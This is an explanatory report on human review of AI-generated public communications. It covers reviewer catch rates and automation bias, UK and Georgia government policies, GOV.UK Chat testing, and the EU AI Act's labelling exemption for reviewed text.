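# Human review of public-facing AI output, and voluntary AI use with a right to opt out of sensitive tasks

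## What human review rules ask for and how well review can work

Human review of AI output is a safeguard in which a person checks text, images or code made with AI before it reaches anyone outside the organisation, and has the power to change or stop it. It became a common workplace rule once staff began drafting with generative AI, software such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini that writes fluent text on request.

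A typical policy lets staff use approved AI tools and requires a person to review anything that goes outside the organisation, such as a press release, customer letter or web page. Staff can decline to use the tools without penalty, especially for sensitive tasks, meaning work where an error or data leak could seriously hurt someone or where personal judgement is essential. Managers collect feedback on the tools and use it to decide what to change. The review clause matters most to the public, but it is often the vaguest part of the policy.

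### What "review" can mean

Suppose a council officer asks an AI tool for a notice about a vaccination clinic. She can read the notice through, which will catch a clumsy sentence or an odd tone. She can check the date, address and age limits against the clinic's booking page. She can sign it off, putting her name on record as the person who accepts its release. Somebody also has to answer for the notice afterwards if it sends people to the clinic on the wrong day.

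Policies tend to use one word for these four acts, though any of them can happen without the others. A manager can sign off a notice she has only skimmed, while the junior who checked the address isn't on the record. Only reading and checking can find errors, and reading alone finds few factual ones, because a wrong date looks just like a right one. Sign-off and later accountability work indirectly, by giving someone a reason to check. If that person has no time to check, the organisation gains little beyond a named person to hold responsible.

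A separate set of terms describes when the person acts. Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) defined them in its 2020 model framework for AI governance. With a human in the loop, the AI only makes recommendations, and nothing happens until a person acts, as when a doctor reviews suggested diagnoses and then makes her own. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can take over. With a human out of the loop, nobody can override the system. The PDPC treats "over the loop" as another name for "on the loop", but DPEX Network's *‘Human-in-the-Loop’ Is Not a Magic Wand* reserves "over" for governance of the system as a whole.

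A rule that a person must review every public output before release puts that person in the loop. An organisation that promises this review for all public-facing content cannot keep the promise if it launches a chatbot on its website, because the chatbot's answers reach the public as soon as it produces them. Staff can at most stay on the loop, watching for complaints and odd cases.

### How many errors get out

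The arithmetic is short. Call the share of drafts that are seriously wrong *e*. Call the share of those faulty drafts that reviewers notice and correct *d*, the catch rate. The share of outputs that go out wrong is then

*e* × (1 − *d*).

A hypothetical office produces 1,000 drafts, with *e* at 5% and *d* at 60%. Fifty drafts are seriously wrong, reviewers fix 30 of them, and the other 20 go out.

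A second reviewer will probably catch a smaller share of the remaining errors than the first caught of the original ones, because a competent person has already missed them. If the second reviewer also caught 60%, she would stop 12 of the remaining 20 errors and let 8 through. But suppose that 30 of the original 50 errors were easy to spot, with each reviewer catching 90% of them, and 20 were hard, with each catching 15%. Each reviewer working alone would still catch 60% of the 50. Together they would let through almost none of the easy errors and about 14 of the hard ones, so nearly 15 faulty outputs would go out instead of 8. In general, two such reviewers release a share of *e* × [(1 − *d*)² + *v*], where *e* is the error rate, *d* is the average catch rate, and *v* is the variance of the catch rate from one error to another. The second reviewer therefore adds less when errors differ more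 in how hard they are to see. This calculation assumes that seeing the first reviewer's approval does not sway the second.

Duplicated safety equipment can have the same problem. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) retells the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where every safety system had at least one duplicate. Backup cooling started within seconds, as designed, but the water could not get through because workers had left valves closed after a test two days earlier. No indicator in the control room showed that the valves were closed. The practical lesson for documents is to give the second reviewer a different job from the first. For example, one could read the draft while the other starts from the source and looks for what the draft left out.

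The formula also shows that an organisation learns little by counting corrections. Thirty corrections per 1,000 drafts could come from the office above, which releases 20 errors. They could also come from an office where 3% of drafts are wrong and reviewers catch every error, or from one where 15% are wrong and reviewers catch a fifth, releasing 120. An organisation can't distinguish these cases without knowing how many errors the drafts contained. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) recommends adding known errors to the drafts and measuring how many the reviewers detect. Researchers have run tests of this kind on doctors who check AI-drafted replies to patients, but the ordinary office with a review rule has no figure for *d*.

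The catch rate *d* also falls when the tool improves, because people gradually pay less attention to a system that rarely fails. Margondai and colleagues cite a field experiment by Dell'Acqua (2022), in which recruiters who received higher-quality AI advice evaluated résumés less carefully, and performed worse, than recruiters who received deliberately imperfect advice. If a better model halves *e* in the invented office to 2.5%, but reviewers get used to clean drafts and catch only 20% of the faulty ones, 20 faulty outputs again get past review.

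### Automation bias and fluent text

Much of what keeps *d* down is what psychologists call automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it as one would check a person's. As *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises it, people make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice and errors of omission when they miss problems that the machine did not flag. A reviewer of drafts makes an error of commission by leaving a false sentence in, and an error of omission by failing to notice that a product-recall notice mentions only one of two faulty batches.

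The effect can be very large. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms next to suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. Margondai and colleagues report that when the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45%. Accuracy fell less among more experienced radiologists, but it still fell. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. They corrected wrong suggestions less often when correcting took extra effort, and also when they held a more favourable view of AI. A review screen with a one-click "approve" button and a long form for changes is therefore likely, by itself, to lower the share of errors that reviewers catch.

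Those experiments used ratings and labels. Prose adds another difficulty, because people tend to judge text true when it is easy to process, and generative models write fluently whether or not the content is accurate, as *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites studies in which users took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign that an answer was right.

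Asking an AI tool to explain its answers can make human review worse. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments for patients described on paper. They made significantly worse choices when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation. The research that *Trusting the Tool* draws on suggests that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. A link to the exact paragraph of a source makes checking easy, but a persuasive argument that the answer is correct does not.

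### Two objections to review rules

Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Some restrict decisions made by machine alone, some require that officials keep their discretion, and others require meaningful human involvement. Green argues that the evidence suggests people cannot provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies nevertheless make flawed tools easier to adopt. An agency that faces doubts about its algorithm can point to the human reviewer instead of fixing the algorithm. The public gets a false sense of security, and when harm follows, both agency and vendor can shift the blame. Green would require institutions to show that their proposed form of oversight works before relying on it.

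The policies he studied dealt with government algorithms, many of which produced scores, but the formula shows how his argument also applies to a press office. A manager who believes that reviewers catch 95% of errors may tolerate a drafting tool that gets one draft in five seriously wrong, since only 1% of outputs would go out wrong. If reviewers actually catch 60%, the figure is 8%. The manager accepts the tool because of a mistaken belief about review. Something similar happened with IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. According to the EDPS, its providers assumed that oncologists would catch any errors, but many of the doctors lacked the time, the tools or the understanding of the system to challenge it.

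Elish objects that the nearest human operator can take the blame for a failure he had little control over, which protects the system's reputation. Elish calls this a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. At Three Mile Island, the operators had no direct gauge of the cooling water in the steam generator and had to infer it from another tank, which misled them because it stayed full. They did make the accident worse by shutting off pumps, but the newspapers wrote of human error and said far less about the control room's design or the managers who had let a known filter problem continue. A reviewer who must approve 200 AI drafts a day without access to the sources is in a similar position, and the organisation can tell from her sign-off whom to discipline.

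In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants supervised an AI system in a scenario that ended in a drone crash. Those who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those who had one. These results concern feelings, not how many errors people catch, but they cast doubt on the hope that a signature by itself makes people careful.

### When review works

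Defenders of review accept most of this evidence but draw a different conclusion from it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person can reliably reduce risk when four conditions hold. She needs causal power, meaning she can take an action that changes the outcome; epistemic access, meaning she knows enough about the situation to see the risk and know what to do about it; self-control, including the ability to stay attentive; and fitting intentions, meaning she wants to prevent the harm. In an office, this means the reviewer must have authority, skill and information, enough time, and no reason to approve output without properly checking it.

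Sterz and colleagues add that the first three conditions are together enough to make a person morally responsible. This partly answers Elish, since a moral crumple zone results when an organisation assigns blame to a person without putting those conditions in place.

In several of the EDPS's cases, a single condition failed. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups. Advisers could formally override it, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. Australia's Robodebt scheme sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients. Staff had the power and understanding to stop a wrong notice, but their targets rewarded volume, and many notices went out without proper review.

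In May 2026, eight months after publishing those cases, the same office turned the conditions into a self-assessment list, EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). It includes a maximum workload per shift, authority to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal, planted anomalies to keep reviewers alert, and independent checks by more than one person on high-stakes decisions. Under the checklist, a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly should not be in production. The checklist includes no measurements, so how far any one item raises *d* is unknown.

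Margondai and colleagues report a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI. The combinations beat people working alone, but on average did worse than the better of the two, person or AI, working alone. Adding the person's judgement helped when the person was stronger than the AI, but made the result worse than the AI's alone when the AI was stronger. Most of the experiments used older and simpler systems, and they measured joint decisions rather than the checking of drafts. Still, they suggest that an organisation should pick reviewers who are better at the subject than the tool is, which gets harder as the tools improve.

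### Why general-purpose models are harder to check

Most of the older research concerns narrow AI, built for one task and producing a score or a category. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, use the case of policing to argue that review made sense for such tools because the human and the machine did different jobs. The tool produced a risk score with a known error rate, and the officer weighed it against information the tool could not access. A general-purpose model writes the analysis itself. To find a mistake in its summary of a case file, the reviewer must already know what the file contains or read it, which is the work the tool was supposed to save. Relins and Birks conclude that an organisation cannot have both the full time saving and meaningful oversight, and they call the usual promise of both incoherent.

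Checking often takes much less time than writing. A press officer can compare the six figures in a two-page release with the published table in a few minutes. This is less true when the error is an omission or a slant. If a model summarises 400 responses to a public consultation and leaves out the main objection, no sentence in the summary is false, and only someone who has read the responses will notice. An organisation's policy probably calls both jobs "review", but the organisation could reasonably expect a high catch rate for the first and a low one for the second.

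Relins and Birks also question reserving careful review for high-stakes uses. A supervisor may rely on an AI summary of an incident report when deciding whether to escalate a safeguarding concern, even though the summary seems like a clerical convenience. Internal and external text are also hard to separate, because an unchecked internal briefing can supply the facts for a later public statement, and the person who reviews that statement may well check it against the briefing.

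Mitchell and colleagues find that the burden of checking AI agents, systems that carry out many steps on their own, rests on users. Companies tell users to "review" and "double-check" but give them little means of doing so. People who must approve one step after another stop paying attention, which the paper calls approval fatigue. Some of its remedies suit an ordinary office. Reviewers can write down their own view before they see the AI's, and regularly do the underlying task unaided to keep the skill to judge it. The organisation can keep review away from anyone who gains from a quick approval. It can also plant errors and send a reviewer who misses them for a break or retraining, although Mitchell and colleagues concede that this is workplace surveillance and that managers could turn the results into a performance score. All of these measures use up reviewing time, and *Flow-by-Flow*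 argues that review becomes nominal where drafts keep arriving faster than people can read them.

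## Public communications by the UK government and the state of Georgia

The UK government and the US state of Georgia both have written rules requiring human oversight of AI-made material for the public. The British rule requires different kinds of oversight for press releases and chatbots. Georgia's rule requires a qualified person to review all such material and to be named on its label.

### The British rule

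Government Communications leads communications work across the UK civil service. Its *Generative AI policy* lists things communicators will not do, including using generative AI "to deliver communications to the public without human oversight". The rule's stated aims are accuracy, inclusivity and less bias.

The policy divides public communications into static and dynamic content. Static content, such as a press release, a printed poster or a direct mail letter, stays the same after it is published. Oversight of this content takes place during production and review, and includes the communicators who create it and the lead responsible for the activity. Dynamic content is what software produces while people use it, such as chatbot answers and automatically generated digital adverts. Oversight of these services takes place during production, configuration, testing and evaluation, all "before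 they go live", and includes the technical team that builds the service and the communicators responsible for it.

A press release therefore involves two roles, its creator and the activity lead. The policy does not specify what either must check or require them to record their checks. Outside suppliers must follow the same policy and remain responsible for their own use of AI.

Guidance on Assist, the profession's in-house AI tool, is stricter about who reviews AI output. Government Communications' *Assist Cheat Sheet For senior leaders* (2025) advises leaders to remind their teams regularly that subject matter experts must critically review and refine all of it. For a release about vaccines, the reviewer could be someone from the health team, who may be neither the communicator nor the lead.

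### Why it matters whether the text is fixed

A reviewer can read the exact text of a press release before it is published, which isn't possible with a chatbot's answers. Reviewing static text therefore raises the catch rate *d*, while testing a chatbot before launch lowers the error rate *e*. Once the chatbot is live, *d* is zero, and only automatic filters can stop a wrong answer from reaching the person who asked.

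This can still be a serious safeguard. GOV.UK Chat answers the public's questions from guidance on the British government's website. It is an example of dynamic content, though it is run by the Government Digital Service (GDS) rather than Government Communications. GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that the team scored 1,084 question-and-answer pairs from a website pilot and reviewed answers to 1,338 questions from a pilot in the government's app. Accuracy rose from 76% at the earliest benchmark to 90%. An answer counted as accurate only if it met all the standards of published content, and many of the failures were incomplete answers. These tests give GDS an estimate of *e*, which an ordinary press office lacks.

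Samples can miss rare faults. If the 1,338 answers were a random sample, they would be enough to estimate overall accuracy to within about two percentage points, but a fault affecting one answer in 2,000 would be slightly more likely than not to be missing from them. The chatbot handled more than 15,000 questions between its quiet release on 26 March 2026 and its official launch on 14 May, according to the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). In 15,000 answers, that fault would appear seven or eight times, and at 90% accuracy about 1,500 answers would fall short of the standard.

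Chatbot errors are also harder to notice than errors in a press release. If a press release gives a wrong date, everyone sees it at once, so a journalist or a colleague will probably notice and the office can issue a correction. A wrong chatbot answer reaches one person in private, and the next person who asks may get a different answer, so someone has to look for errors. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes how experts read conversation logs and how automatic monitoring flags possible problems for a person to examine. The British policy doesn't require this human oversight after launch, since its clause on dynamic content covers only stages before launch.

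The clause also leaves open whether changes made after launch need new testing. The US government launched a chatbot on America.gov on 29 September 2026. Two days later, The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reported that the chatbot had at first contradicted some of President Trump's false claims, including one about the 2020 election, but had then stopped addressing certain political questions. Any check of those answers before launch was by then out of date. A strict reader of the British policy could treat each change of settings as a new launch that needs new testing.

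### Georgia's standard

*Generative AI Responsible Use* (2025), standard SS-25-001 of the Georgia Technology Authority, the state's technology agency, took effect on 1 July 2025. It binds the state's executive agencies, with some exceptions, such as the university system and departments headed by elected constitutional officers. Its main requirement is that qualified personnel review and validate all AI-generated content, including code and summaries, before any official use. The requirement does not distinguish between static and dynamic content. It also covers internal briefings, which addresses the worry Relins and Birks raised about unchecked internal text feeding a public statement.

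Georgia's standard defines qualified personnel as subject-focused state employees who would have been responsible for the content without the AI tool. The reviewer is therefore someone who could have written the text. Often, though, the reviewer will also have prompted the tool and will be checking their own draft, whereas the British rule at least involves a second role.

Agencies must also set up human-in-the-loop workflows, "especially for moderate- and high-risk use cases". The standard defines a use as high-risk if it could affect legal rights, access to benefits, public safety or public trust, but it does not define moderate risk. Almost anything a state agency announces could affect public trust, so a cautious agency might classify most of its press releases as high-risk.

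Labels must name the tool, summarize the prompt or task, and identify the staff who reviewed or edited the content. The sample label in the standard names the tool and the employee but doesn't summarize the prompt. Agencies must also keep audit trails of prompts, responses and reviews, and be prepared for the public to ask to see them.

The Georgia Technology Authority's *Guidelines for state entities when using Generative AI* (2025), a companion document that took effect the same day, has a narrower labelling rule. Staff cite AI when its content appears in the finished work, but need not when it only helped them brainstorm. The citation it recommends for official documents includes the model, prompt, company and date, but not the reviewer. The US Department of the Interior's *Policy on Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI)*, signed in February 2026, also leaves out the reviewer,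 suggesting a label with only the tool, month and year. The Georgia guidelines do tell reviewers to find a reliable source for every fact the AI provides.

### A press release under both rules

Suppose a communications officer asks an AI tool to draft a press release about a home heating grant. The draft gives the closing date as 31 March instead of 13 March and includes a quotation from the head of the department that the tool made up.

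In Britain, the officer and her lead both read the draft. If they read only for tone, they will probably miss the wrong date. The policy forbids misleading content, so releasing the invented quotation would break it, but the policy doesn't require anyone to check for invented quotations. The release probably won't be labelled as AI-drafted, because communicators promise to declare such uses of AI only "when doing so supports the key messages of a campaign". A month later, a reader who missed the deadline can tell that the date was wrong, but not that AI drafted the release or whether the lead ever opened it.

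In Georgia, the officer who would otherwise have written the release must validate it. If the tool was ChatGPT, the quotation violates the Georgia Technology Authority's *ChatGPT (Open AI) Guidelines for Use*, which prohibit generating statements that falsely seem to come directly from an official. Whether the date stays in the release still depends on whether the officer looks it up, but the published release names the tool, the task and the officer, and the agency keeps the prompt, the raw draft and a record of the review.

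Those records would let an auditor estimate the share of errors that reviewers catch, which most organisations can't do. The auditor could check 200 raw drafts against their sources and count the errors that were gone by the time of release, without having to plant any. The standard doesn't tell agencies to do this. The annual audits it requires cover the AI system's accuracy, bias and security weaknesses, so an agency could pass them even if its reviewers approved everything they saw.

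### A chatbot answer under both rules

The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which publishes tax guidance, tested GOV.UK Chat in May 2026. According to LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), the group asked whether capital gains tax would be due if someone gave a house to their sister, and the chatbot answered that no tax would arise. Tax can be due, because the rules generally treat such a gift as a disposal at market value. LITRG also asked whether a person with a £33,000 pension had to give back a heating payment. The chatbot began with a confident no and only later advised checking total taxable income, to which the £35,000 threshold applies.

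A chatbot with this fault could comply fully with the British rule. Its builders would have configured, tested and evaluated it before launch, but at 90% accuracy some answers would still be wrong. A second AI model screens each answer for tone, quality and anything that amounts to advice before the user sees it. Staff at the Government Digital Service (GDS) can find the exchange afterwards in logs that they keep for 12 months. The "Human review" entry in the official transparency record, GDS's *DSIT: GOV.UK Chat*, describes review by the user, whom the service encourages to check the linked pages. Users can ignore the answer, but they asked because they didn't know the rules. LITRG advises them to take screenshots of the answers, which gives them their own record.

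The PDF edition of Georgia's standard includes a traffic-light table of common uses, in which the Georgia Technology Authority allows public chatbots after a review for bias and safety. Chatbots may help with frequently asked questions if the answers carry an AI label, and agencies should monitor performance and give users a way to reach a human. Agencies must not let chatbots answer legal, medical or emergency questions. Read strictly, the standard's main clause would rule out these chatbots, because each answer is AI-generated content in official use and an employee would have to validate it and put their name on it first.

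Whether a gift creates a tax bill is arguably a legal question. If so, a Georgia chatbot that followed the table would refuse to answer it and refer the person to a member of staff. The state compensates for the lack of a reviewer by limiting the subjects the chatbot can address, which would have prevented this particular mistake. However, these limits also mean the chatbot turns away some of the people who most need an answer.

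### What a named reviewer gains and risks

An employee whose name will appear on a release has a good argument for more time to check it, and a reason to hold it back if she doesn't get that time. The record of her review can also protect her, for example by showing that she asked for someone from the grants team to confirm the closing date and her manager released the text anyway.

Being named also puts her at risk. The label leaves out the manager who set her workload and the officials who chose the tool, which makes it easy to put her in Elish's moral crumple zone. Georgia's standard does not guarantee her time or the right to refuse. An angry applicant who missed the deadline can look her up by name. "Reviewed by" also reads the same whether she skimmed the text or checked every figure, so the label may reassure the public more than it should. A label stating that she had checked the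 dates and amounts against the grant rules would give readers more information and make her answerable only for work she had done.

British communicators have some of the same responsibility, but not publicly. In its public record for Assist, the Cabinet Office states that the tool's terms of service make users responsible for "the appropriate onward use of the outputs".

### How a government team listed its own weak points

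Government Communications' *The Mitigating 'Hidden' AI Risks Toolkit* gives terms like these as an example of a weak safeguard. Holly Marquez and Moira Nicolson of the Cabinet Office's behavioural science team wrote the toolkit from their experience with Assist, and they compare such terms to the "may contain nuts" warning on food, which many people never read. Assist also requires users to complete training that covers how to check outputs before they can use it. The toolkit is unusually frank about review for a government document. It cites Green's paper on the flaws of human oversight and treats reliance on oversight alone as a risk.

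The Assist team ran a pre-mortem, which means imagining that a project has failed and working out why. The team surveyed and interviewed users and read random samples of anonymised prompts. Many early users were summarising documents and drafting communications plans, so the team asked how each use could go wrong if more people took it up. The toolkit's questions about quality include whether people know enough to tell that an output is wrong, whether deadlines will stop them checking, and whether managers might cut a team because they overestimate the tool.

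Two of the invented cases show how review can fail despite good intentions. Nithya, an analyst with little knowledge of a new policy, has to write an urgent briefing. She pastes in AI text after a quick check for obvious errors, and colleagues start citing it before anyone finds out that it is wrong. Sarah must check an AI tool's scores for job applicants. She changes none of them because each comes with a plausible reason and she assumes her employer wouldn't have supplied an unreliable tool. Her case adds to the usual account of automation bias because the organisation's approval of the tool makes the reviewer less careful.

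The team identified more than 100 risks, ranked them by likelihood and severity in workshops, and cut the list to 33. Each category of risk has a team member who monitors it, and the team meets every fortnight to discuss what has changed. It decided that reviewers need relevant expertise, adequate time, and the authority to challenge an output or the use of the tool. Sterz and colleagues reached similar conditions from philosophy.

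In the heating grant example, the lead would need to know the grant's rules, have half an hour free on the afternoon of the announcement, and be able to hold a release that a minister wants out that day. The generative AI policy doesn't guarantee her any of these. The toolkit's examples of how the team tracked risks are login rates and staff surveys, neither of which measures how many errors reviewers miss.

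### Amendments and audits since August 2025

In July 2026 the British policy was still dated 1 August 2025, but its wording had changed slightly. The version online in December 2025 referred to the Government Publicity Conventions, while the July version refers to the profession's own guiding principles. The page's list of updates omits this change, although Government Communications promises in the policy to publish a log of changes. The oversight clauses stayed the same in substance. Communicators must also follow the latest official guidance, so their duties can change without a change to the policy. One such change came in January 2026 with a new Data and AI Ethics Framework, listed in the UK government's *Guidance for AI adoption*.

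Georgia's standard showed no amendments as of June 2026. HB 147, a bill in the Georgia General Assembly, would have required a yearly inventory of the AI systems that agencies use, including whether each had gone through an impact assessment, and an annual report to the governor and legislators. BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, marked the bill dead on 2 April 2026. The standard already requires agencies to submit an inventory to the Technology Authority, but under the bill the results would have been reported to legislators.

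In July 2026, PSHRA's *GTA, Darwin AI Partner to Build Groundwork for Georgia Statewide AI Governance* reported a partnership between the authority and Darwin AI, whose software is meant to manage policy, records and compliance across agencies. SalesTechStar's *Georgia Lays the Foundation for Responsible AI in State Government* quoted the state's chief information officer, who expected the partnership to help "establish enterprise-wide oversight". Georgia was apparently still building the means to enforce the standard a year after it took effect.

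Neither government appears to have published an audit of whether staff follow its review rule. When a member of parliament asked in January 2026 how the Cabinet Office ensured that AI-driven communications were accurate, the minister Nick Thomas-Symonds pointed to official guidance that includes the generative AI policy, according to Parallel Parliament's *Information Services* (2026). An auditor in Georgia could start from the stored prompts and drafts, if agencies have kept them, while a British auditor would have to ask people what they remember.

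## The European Union's labelling exemption for reviewed text

Under Georgia's standard, AI-generated content carries a label and the name of the employee who reviewed it. In the European Union, human review can remove the need for a label. Article 50(4) of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires organisations to disclose that AI generated or altered certain published texts, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The article has applied since 2 August 2026.

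The exemption covers only text. The same article requires disclosure of deepfakes (AI-made images, audio or video that could pass for real people, places or events), even if an editor has checked them carefully.

### Which texts need a label

The labelling duty falls on the organisation that uses the AI system, not on the employee who types the prompt. It applies when the organisation publishes AI text to inform the public on matters of public interest. Most of the difficulty is in deciding which texts meet that condition.

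The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret the labelling duty broadly. A text is published if a fairly large, open-ended group of unrelated people can read it, even behind a paywall. Public interest includes politics, public services, health, the environment, consumer safety, and any economic or scientific development that people might reasonably debate. The duty therefore covers an AI summary of a newspaper article about a town council's decision, and investor information in a listed company's report. It doesn't cover novels, internal memos or advice to a single client. Most adverts and product descriptions are also outside its scope, unless they make claims about matters such as health or safety.

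A chatbot's news summary is not published either if only the person who asked for it can see it. A service like GOV.UK Chat would therefore fall outside this clause, although a separate part of Article 50 requires chatbots to make clear that they are AI.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means. The European Commission approved the guidelines' wording in *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission*, dated 20 July 2026, but delayed their application until they are formally adopted in all the EU's languages.

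### What counts as review

An organisation may leave out the label only if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for its publication.

The European Commission defines human review as a deliberate examination of a text's substance, including at least fact-checking, by someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement. Editorial control means that a responsible editor or editorial body can approve, change or reject the substance, and actually uses that power. Spell-checking, automated review, quick approval without engaging with the content, and merely having an editorial policy do not meet these requirements.

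This is much more specific than the British policy's "human oversight". The exemption requires someone to check the text, not just read it or sign it off. It is less clear how thorough the check must be, so a reviewer could verify two figures out of ten and believe she had fact-checked the text.

Editorial responsibility means ultimate legal responsibility for publishing the text. A company, an individual or an editorial board can hold it, and the guidelines recommend publishing contact details where people can easily find them. A company can name itself or a job function, so unlike Georgia's label, the rule doesn't have to expose an individual reviewer to public blame. The Commission accepts these details in a website's terms and conditions, but doesn't accept an AI label there, because users often don't read the terms.

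### A news story, a health page and a market report

Suppose a local newspaper uses AI to draft a story about a council's vote to close a swimming pool. An editor who covers the council checks the vote and the closing date against the minutes and confirms the quotations. The publisher gives its contact details on its website. The story needs no label. It would need a label if a second AI system had edited the draft and the editor had only corrected the grammar. The guidelines list almost exactly that case among their examples of text that doesn't qualify for the exemption.

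A company that sells vitamin supplements might use AI to write a page on whether vitamin D prevents fractures. The rule covers the page because it makes health claims, even though the company is trying to sell something. The company can publish the page without a label if a pharmacist checks every claim and dose against current medical advice and the company accepts editorial responsibility. A review for tone by a marketing manager wouldn't be enough, because the manager lacks the relevant knowledge. The pharmacist can work for the company that profits from the page, because the guidelines require reviewers to have knowledge and judgement but not independence. The guidelines also allow a company's own compliance staff to review its sustainability reports.

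Automated market reports are harder to exempt. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) gives the example of a financial company whose AI system publishes market commentary without substantive human review, which could trigger the disclosure duty. A website that publishes a report every 15 minutes over an eight-hour trading day produces 32 a day. If each review took ten minutes, an analyst would spend more than five hours a day on them, and every report would be delayed by ten minutes. Testing the system before launch wouldn't qualify the reports for the exemption, which depends on review of the text itself. The website would probably label the automated reports, and perhaps have the analyst review one longer report at the end of the day.

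### When AI changes the text after sign-off

Many publishing systems change a text after an editor has approved it, and may shorten it for a phone app, write a new headline or translate it. Under the European Commission's guidelines, any substantive AI change after review cancels the exemption, and the publisher must treat the result as AI-generated.

In the vitamin example, the pharmacist might approve the sentence "Vitamin D may reduce fractures in some older adults with a deficiency." A tool that shortens the page could change this to "Vitamin D reduces fractures in older adults." The pharmacist never saw this claim, so the company must have someone review the short version or label it.

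An automatic spelling correction presumably does not count as "substantive". Whether a new headline does is debatable, since a few words can change what readers take from a story. The simplest way to comply is to have a person review the text after all the AI steps, and the guidelines accept an AI-supported translation that a person has reviewed. A publisher that translates each story into eight languages then needs each version reviewed by someone who can read it, or a label on any version nobody has checked.

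### What the Code of Practice requires

The Commission also supports the voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which organisations can sign to show that they comply. Independent experts Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues wrote the code, which was published on 10 June 2026. Under the code, labels for unreviewed text must clearly show the letters "AI", for example near the headline. Commitment 4 in the code's second section deals with review.

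Media companies that already follow editorial standards and come under media regulation or self-regulation can rely on their existing procedures. All other signatories must have a policy for review before publication, in proportion to their size and resources. The policy must give the name, role and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility, and outline the organisation's review measures and the staff assigned to them. Signatories must publish contact details for the responsible person, company or function. They do not have to document individual reviews, though they may record more.

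The supplement company could meet the documentation requirement with a two-page document. It might state that the head of medical content is responsible, that a pharmacist checks every health page against named sources, and that two pharmacists spend a day a week on this work. The document would not show whether either pharmacist had opened the vitamin D page.

William Fry, an Irish law firm, advises that organisations will need "documented editorial workflows with named responsibility". That fits the Code if it means documenting the process. But under the guidelines an editorial policy alone doesn't count as review, so a company with only the paperwork Commitment 4 requires has no proof that it reviewed a particular text. If someone complains about the vitamin D page, a dated note from the pharmacist listing the sources she checked would be much better evidence than the policy.

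The Code also appears to contain a drafting error. It defines the texts that need labels as those published without review *and* for which nobody holds editorial responsibility. Read literally, this definition would let a publisher avoid labelling unreviewed text by accepting responsibility for it. The Act doesn't allow this, because its exemption requires both review and editorial responsibility, and the Code does not replace the Act.

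### Is removing the label a good reward for review?

The exemption gives publishers a reason to pay for human review. A company that expects readers to distrust an AI label can avoid the label by having a competent person review the text. Requiring labels on all text that AI helped produce would remove this incentive, and as more writers use AI, the labels could become so common that readers ignore them.

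Press freedom is another argument for the design. If newspapers had to keep a file on every review for officials to inspect, the files could reveal how editors made decisions or who their sources were. Commitment 4 expressly protects editorial independence and journalists' sources. The lack of paperwork also helps small organisations. A charity that publishes three AI-assisted health pages a month can have a nurse check them without building a records system.

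The drawback is that nobody outside the organisation can see the review. Readers cannot tell whether an unlabelled text was written entirely by a person, written by AI and carefully checked, or written by AI and illegally published without a check. They can find out who is responsible for the website and complain, but they first need a reason to suspect the text.

The exemption also fits poorly with the label's stated purpose. According to Bontcheva and colleagues, disclosure is meant to inform people about a text's artificial origin, not its trustworthiness. Review can make a text more trustworthy, but it doesn't change where the text came from. Readers can't tell from a missing label whether AI wrote an article about an election. The exemption makes more sense if the aim is to warn people about unchecked text.

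Even as a warning, the label's usefulness depends on how many errors reviewers catch. Suppose 5% of a publisher's AI drafts are seriously wrong. If reviewers catch 60% of those, 2% of its unlabelled texts will be wrong, compared with 5% of its labelled, unreviewed ones, so the label is useful to readers. If reviewers catch only 10%, the unlabelled figure is 4.5%, and the label is much less useful. Neither the Code nor the guidelines require anyone to measure the catch rate, and the research on automation bias gives little reason to assume it is high.

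If most AI labels appear on text that nobody has reviewed, readers may take the label as a sign of poor checking. A newspaper that reviews its AI-drafted stories and still labels them, to be open with readers, could then look less careful than a competitor that does neither. The newspaper would need a longer label, such as "Drafted with AI and checked against the council minutes by our local government editor."

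Regulators have more information than readers do. The policy required by Commitment 4 includes staffing, so an authority can compare staff time with output. Three editors working eight hours each have 1,440 minutes a day. If their website publishes 600 AI-assisted articles a day, they have 2.4 minutes for each, which is hardly enough to check the facts. This calculation can expose the worst content farms, but it can't identify a single article that a conscientious team failed to review.

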